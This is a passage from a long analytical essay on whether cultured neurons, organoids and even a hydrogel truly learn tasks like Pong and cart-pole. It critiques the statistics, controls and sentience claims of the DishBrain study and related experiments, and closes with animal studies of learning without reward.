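| Improvement during the session | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |

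The three conditions did not differ in the first five minutes. In the last fifteen, Stimulus had longer rallies than Silent and No feedback, and Silent did better than No feedback by a smaller margin.

This test has the same problem with repeated sessions. The Stimulus condition improved with a t of 7.48 and a p value of 1.58 × 10⁻¹², which requires about 230 degrees of freedom. Counting each of the 27 cultures once would give 26. With the same t, the p value would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the improvement under Stimulus is again fairly safe. The small advantage of Silent over No feedback is less certain, because it compares 17 cultures with 15 and the Silent cultures did not improve significantly themselves.

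Kagan and colleagues conclude from this comparison that "information alone is insufficient" and that learning requires feedback. How strongly the comparison supports this conclusion depends on what information the No feedback cultures received.

Kagan and colleagues write in their discussion that the No feedback condition inherently offers no opportunity for learning, because a culture can only learn from changes in its input that it can associate with its own earlier activity. But these cultures still received the standard pulses, which encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, so their input still depended on their activity. None of the three conditions tested passive input, which would not depend on the culture's activity.

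A No feedback culture is like the learner in the three-position game that can see the paddle but has no reason to prefer hits. It could have adapted to the way its activity shifted the pulses without its rallies getting any longer. The failure to lengthen rallies is therefore good evidence that seeing the effects of its movements did not lead a culture to favour hits within 20 minutes, but it isn't evidence that the culture learned nothing.

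The No feedback condition also lacked restarts, so each session was effectively one long rally in which the ball followed a predictable path. This may be easier or harder to play than a game with restarts. Comparing each culture with its own resting play corrects for this only if the resting game used the same rule for the ball. A condition that restarted the ball after a miss but left out the silence would have separated the effect of the restart from that of the interruption.

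### Was it surprise?

Kagan and colleagues explain the ranking of the conditions by how unpredictable the cultures' input became after a miss. Random stimulation was the most unpredictable, and the cultures that received it learned. Silence was less unpredictable, but the ball then restarted in a random direction, so a miss still led to more uncertainty than a hit. With no feedback, a miss did not make the input any less predictable. On this account, the cultures learned to hit the ball because hitting it kept their input predictable.

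The ranking fits, but the Stimulus and Silent cultures differed in more than unpredictability. The Stimulus cultures got a burst after each hit and the Silent cultures did not. The random pulses also had twice the voltage of the ordinary ones. No group received only the burst or only the random pulses, so the experiment can't establish whether the cultures learned from their hits, their misses or both.

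To look for surprise more directly, the researchers measured the entropy of the cultures' responses. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of 50 electrodes and worked out the probability *p* that a small time bin contained a spike. The entropy of a cluster is then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits if a bin always or never contains a spike, and is highest, at 1 bit, when a bin is equally likely to contain a spike or not. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random stimulation that followed a miss.

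The comparison of conditions fit the theory less well. Silent feedback also raised the entropy of the cultures' responses, and left it significantly higher than random stimulation did, but the cultures learned less from it. If entropy in the culture measures surprise, and avoiding surprise drives learning, they should have learned more from silence than from random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues reply that entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that the results support the theory without being conclusive.

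The measure may partly explain this result. This comparison used entropy divided by the number of spikes, which favours quiet cultures. A cluster with a spike in one bin out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, or 4.7 bits per expected spike. With a spike in one bin out of a hundred, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits but rises to 8.1 bits per expected spike. If the neurons simply fired less when the stimulation stopped, their score could rise without their activity becoming any harder to predict. The formula also ignores order, so a perfectly regular pattern with a spike in every second bin would get the full 1 bit. For these reasons, the entropy results are weak evidence either for or against the free-energy explanation.

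### A simpler mechanism

Kagan and colleagues also mention a more mechanical possibility. Rapid firing tends to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might stabilise the connections that produced it, while the random stimulation after a miss might disrupt existing connections. A culture would then retain the connections that work without having to predict anything.

A toy example shows how this could work even without the bursts. Suppose a culture can have either a good wiring, which hits 60% of balls, or a bad wiring, which hits 40%. Each miss has a one in ten chance of switching the culture to the other wiring, and hits change nothing. The culture then has a 4% chance per ball of leaving the good wiring and a 6% chance of leaving the bad one, so in the long run it has the good wiring 60% of the time. Its overall hit rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared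 with 50% if it spent equal time in each.

The gain is small, but the culture achieves it without storing any record of which movements worked. Random disruption after each miss is enough, because it makes wiring that leads to misses less stable. This would also explain why the Silent cultures failed to improve, since nothing disrupted their wiring. It does not obviously explain why they did better than the cultures with no feedback.

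Both explanations predict the main result, so repeating the experiment would not distinguish them. One possible test is to record a single random sequence of pulses and play it after every miss. If the effect depends on unpredictability, it should fade as the culture comes to expect the sequence, but if it depends on disruption, it should persist. But a culture might not be able to learn a four-second sequence, in which case the test would be uninformative.

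### Reward by another name

Karl Friston, who co-wrote the study, has said that the cultures have no sense of reward and punishment. But *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi, 2024) describes DishBrain's random stimulation as punishment and its patterned stimulation as reward.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Friston's remark is about whether anything feels good or bad to the culture, or perhaps whether it has a system for registering value. Strong and colleagues describe what the signals do. A burst that makes the preceding activity more likely would act as a reinforcer even if the culture felt nothing.

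If the experimenters swapped the signals, so that hits led to random stimulation and misses led to the burst, the cultures should learn to miss. According to the free-energy explanation, this is because missing would now keep their input predictable. The simpler mechanism predicts the same result, because the bursts would now stabilise the wiring that produces misses. On either explanation, the preference for hits comes from the experimenters' decision about which signal follows which result, not from the neurons or the structure of the game.

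The signals in the Stimulus condition are therefore outcome feedback, whether or not they should be called "reward". DishBrain is good evidence that a learner can improve without receiving a number to maximise, but not that it can improve without outcome feedback, because the only cultures that improved significantly were those that received a distinct signal after each hit and each miss.

### Two disputes

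The study drew a lot of attention, much of it because of its title. In a press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, lead author Brett Kagan said the neurons' modified activity led to "something that resembles intelligence". The paper went further and described the cultures' behaviour as "intelligent and sentient".

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, objected to that claim and defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. Two of the group's thirty members wrote the letter, and the others commented and signed. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, the group also considered the results too weak for such strong conclusions and warned that overselling them could start ethical debates based on a misunderstanding.

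The dispute over the word "sentience" is mostly about definitions. Kagan and colleagues had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they chose the word to be deflationary, in line with its technical use in work on the free energy principle. They propose that future papers include glossaries, and they deny overselling the work, saying that the results had been public as a preprint since 2021 and that they had briefed science reporters carefully.

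Despite the technical definition, readers may still take "sentient" in its ordinary sense, which is able to feel. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because some people use it for responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Playing Brains*, the ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) distinguish the two meanings, accepting that DishBrain meets the minimal definition but thinking it may well not be conscious. They still argue for caution because a refined version very possibly could be. If the free energy principle is also a theory of consciousness, as some of its supporters believe, then systems built on it might suffer.

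None of this, including the dispute over the word "sentience", affects whether the cultures learned. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues hardly address the separate criticism that the evidence is weak. They defend their terms and publicity, and concede that they left out earlier work their critics considered relevant, but they do not discuss the statistics or the controls.

Unlike some other outside experts, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones accepted the effect. She told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was "super cool" but no surprise, since networks of neurons in the brain adapt to sensory input in this way. She described the results as simple circuit responses rather than intelligence in a dish, which seems a fair description of what DishBrain demonstrated. But even a simple circuit response can be interpreted in different ways, and a later experiment without any neurons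 shows why the choice of controls matters.

### A gel that got better at Pong

Strong and colleagues connected the game to a disc of polyacrylamide, a soft gel full of water and charged particles called ions. Ions gather where an electric field is applied, and the gel conducts better there. When the field is switched off, the ions take much longer to spread out than they took to gather, so the gel keeps a physical trace of where it was stimulated.

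The software divided the screen into six areas and applied 20 volts to the part of the gel that matched the ball's area. Meanwhile, sensors measured the electric current at three places corresponding to the top, middle and bottom of the screen. The software drew a curve through the three readings and put the paddle where the curve peaked. The gel got no burst after a hit and no random stimulation after a miss, although a miss restarted the ball.

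Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to 5.1 after about half an hour, and then the gels began to break down. If every ball had the same chance of being hit, the hit rate would have risen from about 81% to 84%. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.00041), but the p value probably overstates the certainty because the test pooled rallies from all the runs. The DishBrain study also pooled data from repeated play.

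This result doesn't contradict the argument that passive input can't teach a learner to hit the ball, even though the gel's input was mostly passive. The pulses encoded the ball's position on the screen, not its position relative to the paddle, and the gel's output had little effect on them apart from the restarts and bounces. But the argument excluded systems whose builder supplies both the goal and the knowledge of which move goes where, and the gel is such a system. Stimulation at the top of the gel gathers ions near the top sensor, and the software sends the paddle to wherever the current is highest. The gel therefore only has to accumulate ions for the paddle to move towards places where the ball has been.

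The controls confirm this. In one, Strong and colleagues rearranged the links between the screen and the stimulating electrodes, so that the ball's height no longer matched the part of the gel being stimulated. Rallies were much shorter and did not lengthen significantly over time. In another, they cut off the stimulation, with a similar result. They also used recorded data to simulate play with the sensors swapped. The simulated paddle did worst, and got worse over time as the gel's memory directed it more precisely to the wrong place.

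Strong and colleagues take these results to show that the gel's improvement depended on accurate information about the game. The results do show this, but they also show that the gel could not adjust to a new arrangement, which one would expect a learner to do. A person playing with the controls reversed starts badly and then improves. The real gels with rearranged inputs showed no sign of such improvement, and nothing in their surroundings could have led them to correct the error.

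A rising score that depends on accurate input therefore doesn't show that a system learned from the results of its actions. Nor does a drop in performance when the experimenter scrambles the input, because a fixed response with some memory will produce both.

The DishBrain experiment controls for this explanation better than the gel experiment does. Its No feedback cultures received the same pulses for the ball's position through the same layout, but they did not improve. If the improvement came from ions, or anything else, slowly accumulating in response to the ball, these cultures should have improved too.

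That comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that frequent bursts and random pulses make the neurons more responsive in general, which might help a culture follow the ball even if the stimulation had nothing to do with its hits and misses. Researchers could check this by recording all the bursts and random pulses from one culture's session and playing them to a second culture at the same times, regardless of what the second culture does. Both would then receive equal amounts of each kind of stimulation, but only the first could learn from it, because the timing would depend on the first culture's hits and misses.

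Another good test would be to reverse the paddle's controls partway through a session. A culture that learns from outcomes should get worse and then recover, while a culture with a fixed response should not recover. Kagan and colleagues did not run either test. They acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their control groups, and suggest that future experiments try stimulation unconnected to the game, or a longer delay between the neurons' activity and its effect.

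## Other experiments with living neurons

Researchers had connected living neurons to robots and simulated bodies for years before a culture played Pong, and other groups have since tried different tasks. A few of these experiments include controls that the Pong study lacked. The neurons also received different signals across experiments, from pulses they couldn't influence to training signals that a computer program chose.

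### Input without feedback

Passive input is enough to change what neurons respond to. Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2015, 2023) stimulated cultured neurons with pulses generated by hidden sources. Each electrode delivered a mixture of the sources, much as a microphone in a crowded room picks up several voices. The cultures came to separate the sources without any feedback.

An example shows how neurons could do this. Suppose one of two sources, X or Y, is active at any moment. Four electrodes each pulse with a probability of 3/4 when X is active and 1/4 when Y is. A neuron that copies a single electrode responds to X 75% of the time and to Y 25%. A neuron that fires only when at least three of the four electrodes pulse responds to X 74% of the time and to Y only 5%. These electrodes often pulse together, so a neuron that strengthens its connections to inputs that are active together could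 end up responding to exactly this group, without any signal that separating the sources is useful.

Slices of cortex can also learn timing. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* describes slices that received red and blue light pulses for 24 hours, with the blue pulse arriving either early or late. The researchers then presented the red pulse alone. The median time of the network's response was 150 milliseconds in neurons from the early group and 479 milliseconds in those from the late group. In the late group, activity generally peaked around the time the blue pulse would have arrived.

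In both cases, the neurons' activity came to carry information about hidden sources or expected times, but it didn't control anything, so there was no behaviour to improve.

In an older experiment, the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, controlled a mobile robot. Researchers then changed the sensitivity of the robot's sensors on one side. According to *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008), the brainstem tended to compensate for the imbalance without a predefined goal or training stimulation, although the long-term changes were unpredictable. This is some evidence that input dependent on the tissue's own actions is enough to change behaviour. But unlike a culture of separated cortical cells, the tissue already had circuits that help a lamprey keep its balance, so evolution may have supplied the tendency to correct an imbalance.

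### Stimulation that stops on success

Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom (2001) used a very simple outcome signal, the end of stimulation. They stimulated a culture periodically at one electrode, watched the response at another, and stopped when the response reached the desired level. The response at the second electrode increased with training.

The silence is outcome feedback because it depends on whether the network has succeeded. Here it followed success, whereas in DishBrain's Silent condition it followed a miss, and those cultures did not improve significantly. There is no reason to think silence itself is good or bad for neurons, so its effect probably depends on what the stimulation was doing before it stopped.

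Stimulation may keep altering the connections more or less at random until the network happens to reach a state with the desired response. The stimulation then stops, and the network stays in that state. A Pong culture would be searching in the same way if misses disrupt its wiring.

Another explanation, which Sinapayen and colleagues (2017) called learning by stimulation avoidance, relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger if A fires shortly before B, and weaker if A fires shortly after B. Suppose a pulse makes A fire and B fires a moment later, which strengthens the connection. If B's firing ends the stimulation, the connection keeps that gain. If it doesn't, the next pulse makes A fire again, now shortly after B, and the connection loses some of the gain. Connections that end the stimulation therefore become stronger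 than those that don't, without the neurons needing to represent success. The explanation works best for rapid pulses, because the weakening requires A to fire again soon after B. Shahaf and Marom used slow pulses, so the random search may describe their experiment better.

Other laboratories found the result difficult to repeat. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, tried the same procedure and found a significant improvement on average, although it did not seem to work in some experiments. The procedure always changed the connections in the network much more than a similar period of random stimulation or no stimulation, even when the training failed.

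Cultures also change without training. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) looked for plasticity in cortical cultures using several stimulation methods, and in nearly all cases the changes were no bigger than those that occurred spontaneously. In any experiment of this kind, spontaneous changes will sometimes improve a culture's score and could be mistaken for learning.

The negative result may partly reflect what the researchers measured. In *Random Neuronal Networks show homeostatic regulation of global activity* (2018), researchers monitored activity for four hours before and four hours after a 30-minute training session. They tested responses to 20 patterns, each made of pulses at two electrodes in quick succession, and found lasting changes in specific pathways while the network kept its overall activity steady. A measure that averages over the whole dish could miss such changes.

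### A program that chooses the stimulus

It is hard to predict which stimulus will change a culture in the desired way. Any stimulus can strengthen some connections and weaken others, and *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (2023) explains that the effect of a given pattern changes as the network changes. Researchers therefore have to keep measuring what each stimulus does during the experiment. One solution is to let a program try stimuli and keep the ones that help.

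Chao and colleagues designed such a program and tested it on a simulated network rather than living cells. They had built the network, which had 1,000 model neurons and 50,000 connections, to behave like a real culture. It controlled a simulated animal, or "animat", whose goal was to stay within 5 units of the centre of a circular field with a radius of 50 units.

Every five seconds, the software sent the network a short sequence of pulses that depended on which quarter of the field the animat was in. The network's response to the last pulse determined the next movement. If the animat moved inwards, the software sent the network random background pulses, which earlier work had shown to stabilise its connections. If the animat moved outwards, the software sent a training pattern of repeated pulses at a pair of electrodes.

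Each quarter had its own pool of 660 training patterns, made from 60 choices for the second electrode and 11 choices of timing. When a pattern led to a better movement, the program added a copy to the pool, which made the pattern more likely to come up again. When the movement got worse, the program removed a copy, unless it was the last one.

The researchers first set the conversion from activity to movement so that the animat moved correctly. After ten minutes, they swapped the input signals for two opposite quarters, which made the animat move outwards in those quarters. In 10 of 15 runs, the animat returned to the centre and stayed there, after about 89 minutes on average. The failures were mostly due to input signals that activated either too small a part of the network or overlapping groups of neurons. With better-chosen signals, all 10 further runs succeeded.

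Since the program was also learning, Chao and colleagues checked whether the network had contributed anything. They repeated the successful runs with plasticity switched off, so the program could choose stimuli as before but the network's connections couldn't change. They concluded that plasticity in the network was essential.

They also ran a version of the replay test that would have been useful for DishBrain. They recorded all the stimulation from a successful run and played it back to the same network in the same initial state. Small random differences soon sent the animat along another path, so the training no longer matched its movements. The results confirmed that training had to depend on the animat's behaviour, and that repeating stimuli that had worked once was not enough.

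A rough calculation suggests that the program had not memorised much. An average successful run lasted 89 minutes, or about 1,070 five-second steps, and the pools for the two swapped quarters held 1,320 patterns in total, so the program could not have tried every pattern even once. It was mostly searching, and the network's connections stored the results. Chao and colleagues also tested a version with only the most frequently used pattern in each quarter. They concluded that the network needed a range of patterns, probably because the same pattern has different effects at different times.

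According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008) then used this approach with living cultures. Those experiments gave promising results, but the simulated network has one big advantage as evidence, because the researchers could switch off its plasticity and change nothing else. The closest equivalent in living tissue is a drug that blocks the receptors needed for connections to change, and such drugs can also affect ordinary signalling.

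### Organoids that balanced a pole

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used a similar approach in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, with three-dimensional tissue grown from mouse stem cells. The organoids played cart-pole, a standard control problem that resembles balancing a ruler on your palm. A pole stands on a virtual cart, and the player pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees.

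The researchers first stimulated individual sites, probably single neurons, to find out which affected which. They then picked two sites to receive the pole's angle and two others to control the cart, preferring pairs with strong direct connections. They could send training signals to another 5 to 12 sites. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in the first 15-minute cycle, they tried different input and output sites.

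During an episode, the organoid received only the pole's angle. It received a training signal between episodes only if the last five episodes had been shorter on average than the last twenty. Suppose the last twenty episodes averaged 12 seconds, and the final five of them lasted 9, 14, 10, 11 and 8 seconds. Those five average 10.4 seconds, so the organoid receives a training signal. If they had averaged 13 seconds, it would have received none.

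This rule responds to changes in performance rather than to its level. If an organoid's times vary randomly around a steady average, the average of the last five will be below the average of the last twenty about half the time, whether the steady average is 5 seconds or 50. An organoid that consistently performs well would therefore get training signals about as often as one that consistently performs badly.

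The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the organoid received no training signals. In the other two, it was stimulated when its performance declined, either at five randomly chosen sites or, in the adaptive condition, at a pair of sites chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm. A cycle counted as proficient if the organoid's 90th-percentile balancing time exceeded 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from the best random controller. The numbers of proficient cycles below are calculated from the percentages that Robbins and colleagues report.

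| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random, five sites | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, reports that success rose from 4.5% with random training to 46% with adaptive training. But the 4.5% comes from experiments that alternated random training with other conditions, while the 46% comes from runs that used adaptive training throughout. When adaptive training was also alternated with other conditions, the success rate was 22.8%, so the fair comparison is a fivefold difference, not a tenfold one. The University of California's notice about a pending patent, *Organoid Training System and Methods*, gives these rates.

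The condition without training is the most relevant to whether feedback is needed. In this condition, every push the organoids gave the cart changed the angle they sensed next. The pole restarted after each fall in all conditions, so the comparison avoids the problem with restarts in the DishBrain study. Only 3 of 131 cycles without training were proficient, which is not far from what a random controller would achieve. Sensing the effects of their actions was apparently not enough for these organoids to learn the task, at least within 15 minutes.

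Random stimulation did slightly better than none (p = 0.031, comparing balancing times). Only the choice of stimulation sites was random. The stimulation still arrived when performance had dropped, so it was outcome feedback, and it may have worked by disrupting whatever the organoid was doing badly. This evidence is weak, though, because each condition had only three proficient cycles.

The advantage of adaptive training is much clearer (p = 0.001 against random stimulation). The cycles came from only 16 organoids, so the usual caution about repeated measurements applies. However, each of the alternating experiments tested at least two conditions on the same tissue, so a few unusually good organoids are less likely to explain the difference.

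Adaptive training also stimulated two sites, while random training stimulated five. Stimulating two sites may work better regardless of how they are chosen. A condition with randomly chosen pairs would have settled this, and replaying the algorithm's choices for one organoid on another would have shown whether the choices had to suit the organoid.

### How much of the learner was the algorithm?

The algorithm keeps a value for each pair of training sites and uses eligibility traces to update them. An eligibility trace is a fading record of what the algorithm did recently, so that it can share out credit when a result arrives late. In a typical version, each pair's value changes by

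Δv = α × e × (change in performance)

where e is 1 just after the program stimulates the pair and shrinks by a fixed factor with each episode. If the factor is 0.8 and performance improves two episodes after the stimulation, the pair gets 0.8² = 64% of the credit that an immediate improvement would have given it.

This is ordinary reward learning by an algorithm on a computer. The algorithm's actions are stimulations of the organoid, and it looks for the ones that increase the balancing time, which it receives as a number. The organoid never receives this number, so in this sense there are two learners, and only the software is maximising a reward.

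The organoid still did some of the learning. The algorithm does not convert the pole's angle into pushes on the cart, and it sends nothing while the organoid is balancing the pole. The tissue must do that conversion, together with the rules for encoding and decoding. In one proficient organoid that the researchers examined, the relation between angle and push had no clear structure in early episodes. Later it approached a smooth curve centred on the upright position, with pushes that depended on which way the pole leaned. The encoding and decoding rules didn't change during the cycle, so the tissue must have changed.

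It is less clear how much the tissue had to learn. The strength of the direct connections measured before training explained about 45% of the variation in best performance between experiments. An organoid with a strong connection from the "leaning left" input to the right output already has something like the required reflex, and training may only have to adjust it. The researchers chose those connections, so part of the performance came from their choice rather than from training.

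The tissue also forgot quickly, with UC Santa Cruz reporting that performance fell back to baseline after a 45-minute rest. But the algorithm could keep its values, which Robbins and colleagues tracked across the many cycles of an experiment. The longer-lasting memory may therefore have been in the software, which would start each cycle with values reflecting which pairs had helped before. This may partly explain why uninterrupted adaptive training did better than adaptive training that alternated with other conditions. To find out how much the stored values matter, researchers could reset them during every rest and check whether the organoids improve more slowly.

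Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the study, noted in UC Santa Cruz's announcement that the organoids had no dopamine, a chemical that brains use in learning from reward. He concluded that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". This seems right about plasticity, since the tissue can clearly change in useful ways. But it doesn't follow that cortical tissue can work out what counts as an improvement. In this experiment, a computer served as the reward system. It measured the balancing time, detected when performance had dropped and selected the correction.

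### Searching for encodings that work

Zhou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the software fixed during each trial, in which a culture looked for food on the simulated grid. But a good deal of selection took place between trials.

The study used 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of interaction. It first tested 1,296 encodings, which differed in features including the frequency and strength of the pulses, each on several cultures. The best 64 went on to a second stage with different cultures, which left 12 that consistently did better than the baselines. In the main test, cultures played five episodes of 30 steps, with two-minute rests between episodes.

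The researchers measured how often the culture's action matched what the sensor called for, such as moving forward when the smell was strongest ahead. Guessing would give 33%. These are the results for the best and worst encodings by score, together with the controls for the top 1%:

| | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Top 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
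| Bottom 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Medium without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Actions reassigned | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

Selecting the best results after the fact makes performance look better than it is. If a thousand agents guess at random for 150 steps, they are right a third of the time on average, but the luckiest ten are right about 44% of the time. The top 1% in this experiment averaged 40% over the five episodes. Luck should have less effect on that average because each encoding's score combined several cultures, but it is still weak evidence of learning.

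The upward trend is better evidence, since choosing runs by their total score would tend to raise scores in all five episodes equally. But for the top 1%, the trend depends almost entirely on the last episode. Scores for the top 10% rose more steadily, but by less. Selection can also produce a trend if scores vary more in later episodes, because luck in those episodes would then have more influence on which encodings ranked highest.

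The control with reassigned actions can't rule out luck. Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best runs and changed which region of the culture stood for which action. There are six ways to match three regions to three actions, and for any step, exactly two of the six give the right action. The six success rates therefore always add up to 2, so when the true assignment's rate rises, for whatever reason, the average of the other five must fall. If the true assignment has a success rate of *a*, the other five average (2 − a)/5. In the last episode, *a* was 0.528, which gives 0.294, the figure they report for the control.

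The medium-only control shows that the electronics could not solve the task without cells. But its success rate was far below chance, perhaps because the empty chip kept producing the same few actions, so it isn't a good stand-in for a culture that fails to learn.

A more convincing test would fix the list of encodings after the first stage and report how all of them performed on new cultures. The second stage comes close, and Zhou and colleagues say that learning carried over to the new cultures. But their main results come from the best performers in that stage.

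Swapping left and right while leaving "forward" alone kept about two thirds of the upward trend, so the cultures had mainly learned when to move forward and had learned much less about which way to turn.

The scoring rule may explain this. An agent scored 2 for reaching the food and −0.2 for hitting a wall. Otherwise, its score was the change in the strength of the smell, which depends on the distance to the food. If turning leaves the agent on the same square, even a correct turn would have scored zero and led to random stimulation. A culture that turned towards the food would then have received the same signal as one that turned away. A reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the value of a turn from what follows it, but a culture may have no way to connect a turn with a burst that arrives a step later.

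Neither the main experiment nor its appendix includes cultures that played without feedback. One baseline replayed spontaneous activity recorded from cultures. A recording can't adapt, so outperforming this baseline doesn't show that feedback was necessary. The DishBrain conditions and the untrained organoids are still the better evidence on that question.

### Did the cultures learn faster than algorithms?

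Zhou and colleagues also compared their cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses an artificial neural network to estimate the value of each action. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best DQNs in a single episode of 150 steps, and 1.25 times as much over five short episodes. Even after the researchers tested around 9,500 settings for the DQN, it needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures.

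The DQN is an odd choice of comparison for such a simple task. The sensor has three readings and the agent has three actions, so a learner could store everything in a table of nine values. Zhou and colleagues rejected table-based methods because they don't capture the complex learning dynamics of neural networks. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of network, but a test of whether living neurons learn faster than software should include the simplest software that can do the task.

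A similar problem affects an earlier comparison based on Pong. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, compared DishBrain cultures with DQN and two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO. Sample efficiency is how much an agent improves for a given amount of experience. A culture played about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so each algorithm also got 70. Only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer.

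Seventy rallies is very little training for deep reinforcement learning, which usually starts with random connections and changes them in small steps. All three algorithms learned the game in an extended run of 11,000 rallies. The result is therefore about early learning, as the paper makes clear. It doesn't show that the cultures would have stayed ahead, and the DishBrain cultures kept no robust improvement from one session to the next.

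A rally also gave the algorithms and the cultures different amounts of experience. After a miss, an algorithm received a number, while a culture received four seconds of stimulation.

The inputs were even less equal. The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is almost exactly what a player needs. Khajehnejad and colleagues tried three kinds of input for the algorithms:

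- The difference between the last two screen images. A paddle that has not moved disappears from such an image.
- The changes in the positions of the ball and paddle. If the ball has moved up two pixels and the paddle has stayed still, the input is the same whether they are close together or far apart.
- The position of the ball without that of the paddle. The researchers intended this as the closest match to DishBrain, but it leaves out the information that made the cultures' input useful.

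An algorithm with no memory can't reliably steer a paddle unless its input indicates where the paddle is. The obvious comparison would have given the algorithms two numbers, the ball's height relative to the paddle and its distance from the paddle. The researchers searched widely for good learning rates and batch sizes, but tuning these can't make up for the missing information about the paddle's position.

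The paper's supplement reports a fairer comparison, using a software agent based on active inference whose model of the game included the positions of both the paddle and the ball. A version that remembered the last seven steps did as well as the human cell cultures, and better on some measures, while a version that remembered three did not. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that biological systems offer real-time learning "unachievable by current silicon-based approaches alone". On this evidence, software can learn Pong as quickly as a dish of neurons if it has the right inputs and a suitable learning rule.

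Several of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, and one held shares in it. Cortical Labs also took part in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which ran on the company's hardware. It would be useful if an independent group chose the algorithms and their inputs, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the results.

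## Animals that learn without being rewarded

In the best-controlled experiments with cultured neurons and organoids, the tissue improved at a task only when it received an outside signal about the result. Animals, however, often learn without rewards, and psychologists have studied this for about a century. An animal can learn what its surroundings are like, what effects its movements have, or which results to pursue. Withholding food removes one reason to prefer a result, but the animal can still learn the first two.

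### A walking kitten and its passenger

In an experiment published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other along with it. Both had much the same view, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own steps. Neither kitten got a reward.

They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and far below the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the apparent drop, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

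Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up that tested whether being carried had simply made the carried kittens reluctant to move. Each kitten saw through one eye while it walked and through the other while it rode. Using the eye it had walked with, it passed the cliff test and stretched out its legs towards an approaching surface. Using the other eye, it failed both tests. A general reluctance to move would have affected its performance with both eyes equally.

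A difference in attention is harder to rule out, because a kitten may look around less when it is being carried. Later researchers gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth without walking, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to hold their attention did not.

The kittens in the cart still controlled their input, though not by walking. The ones watching toy cars had no control over the scene, so they are stronger evidence against Held's conclusion. But even they shifted the image they saw whenever they moved their head or eyes.

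It is also unclear what the original passengers failed to learn. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that they may have seen exactly what the walking kittens saw but not yet learned to connect it with movement. In another follow-up, which fits this reading, former passengers could learn to reach for a surface once they were allowed to walk, although they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked.

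Held's team found similar effects in people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. People who walked around adapted, but people pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who steered the wheelchair themselves did not adapt either, so control over the visual input was apparently not enough unless it came through walking, the movement that had to adapt. But several other laboratories found equal adaptation with active and passive movement, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. Active movement probably helps a good deal, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker than the fame of the carousel experiment suggests.

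The kittens also did not learn from the carousel that falling is bad. The walking kittens learned either to recognise a drop or to steer by what they saw, but they presumably already tended to avoid drops.

### Mice that saw another mouse's run

Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller (2017) used a similar design to study individual neurons. They raised mice in the dark and let them see only in a virtual corridor. For some mice, running produced visual flow, the movement of the scene past the eyes. Others saw the visual flow of a different mouse, so what they saw did not depend on their own running.

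The researchers then measured mismatch responses, which occur when a running mouse sees less flow than expected from its movement, for instance when the corridor suddenly stops. According to *Learning prediction error neurons in a canonical interneuron circuit*, the mice with uncoupled vision had fewer neurons that signalled such a mismatch, and the responses were weaker. A simulated circuit in the same paper showed a similar loss when its visual input was statistically independent of its predictions from movement.

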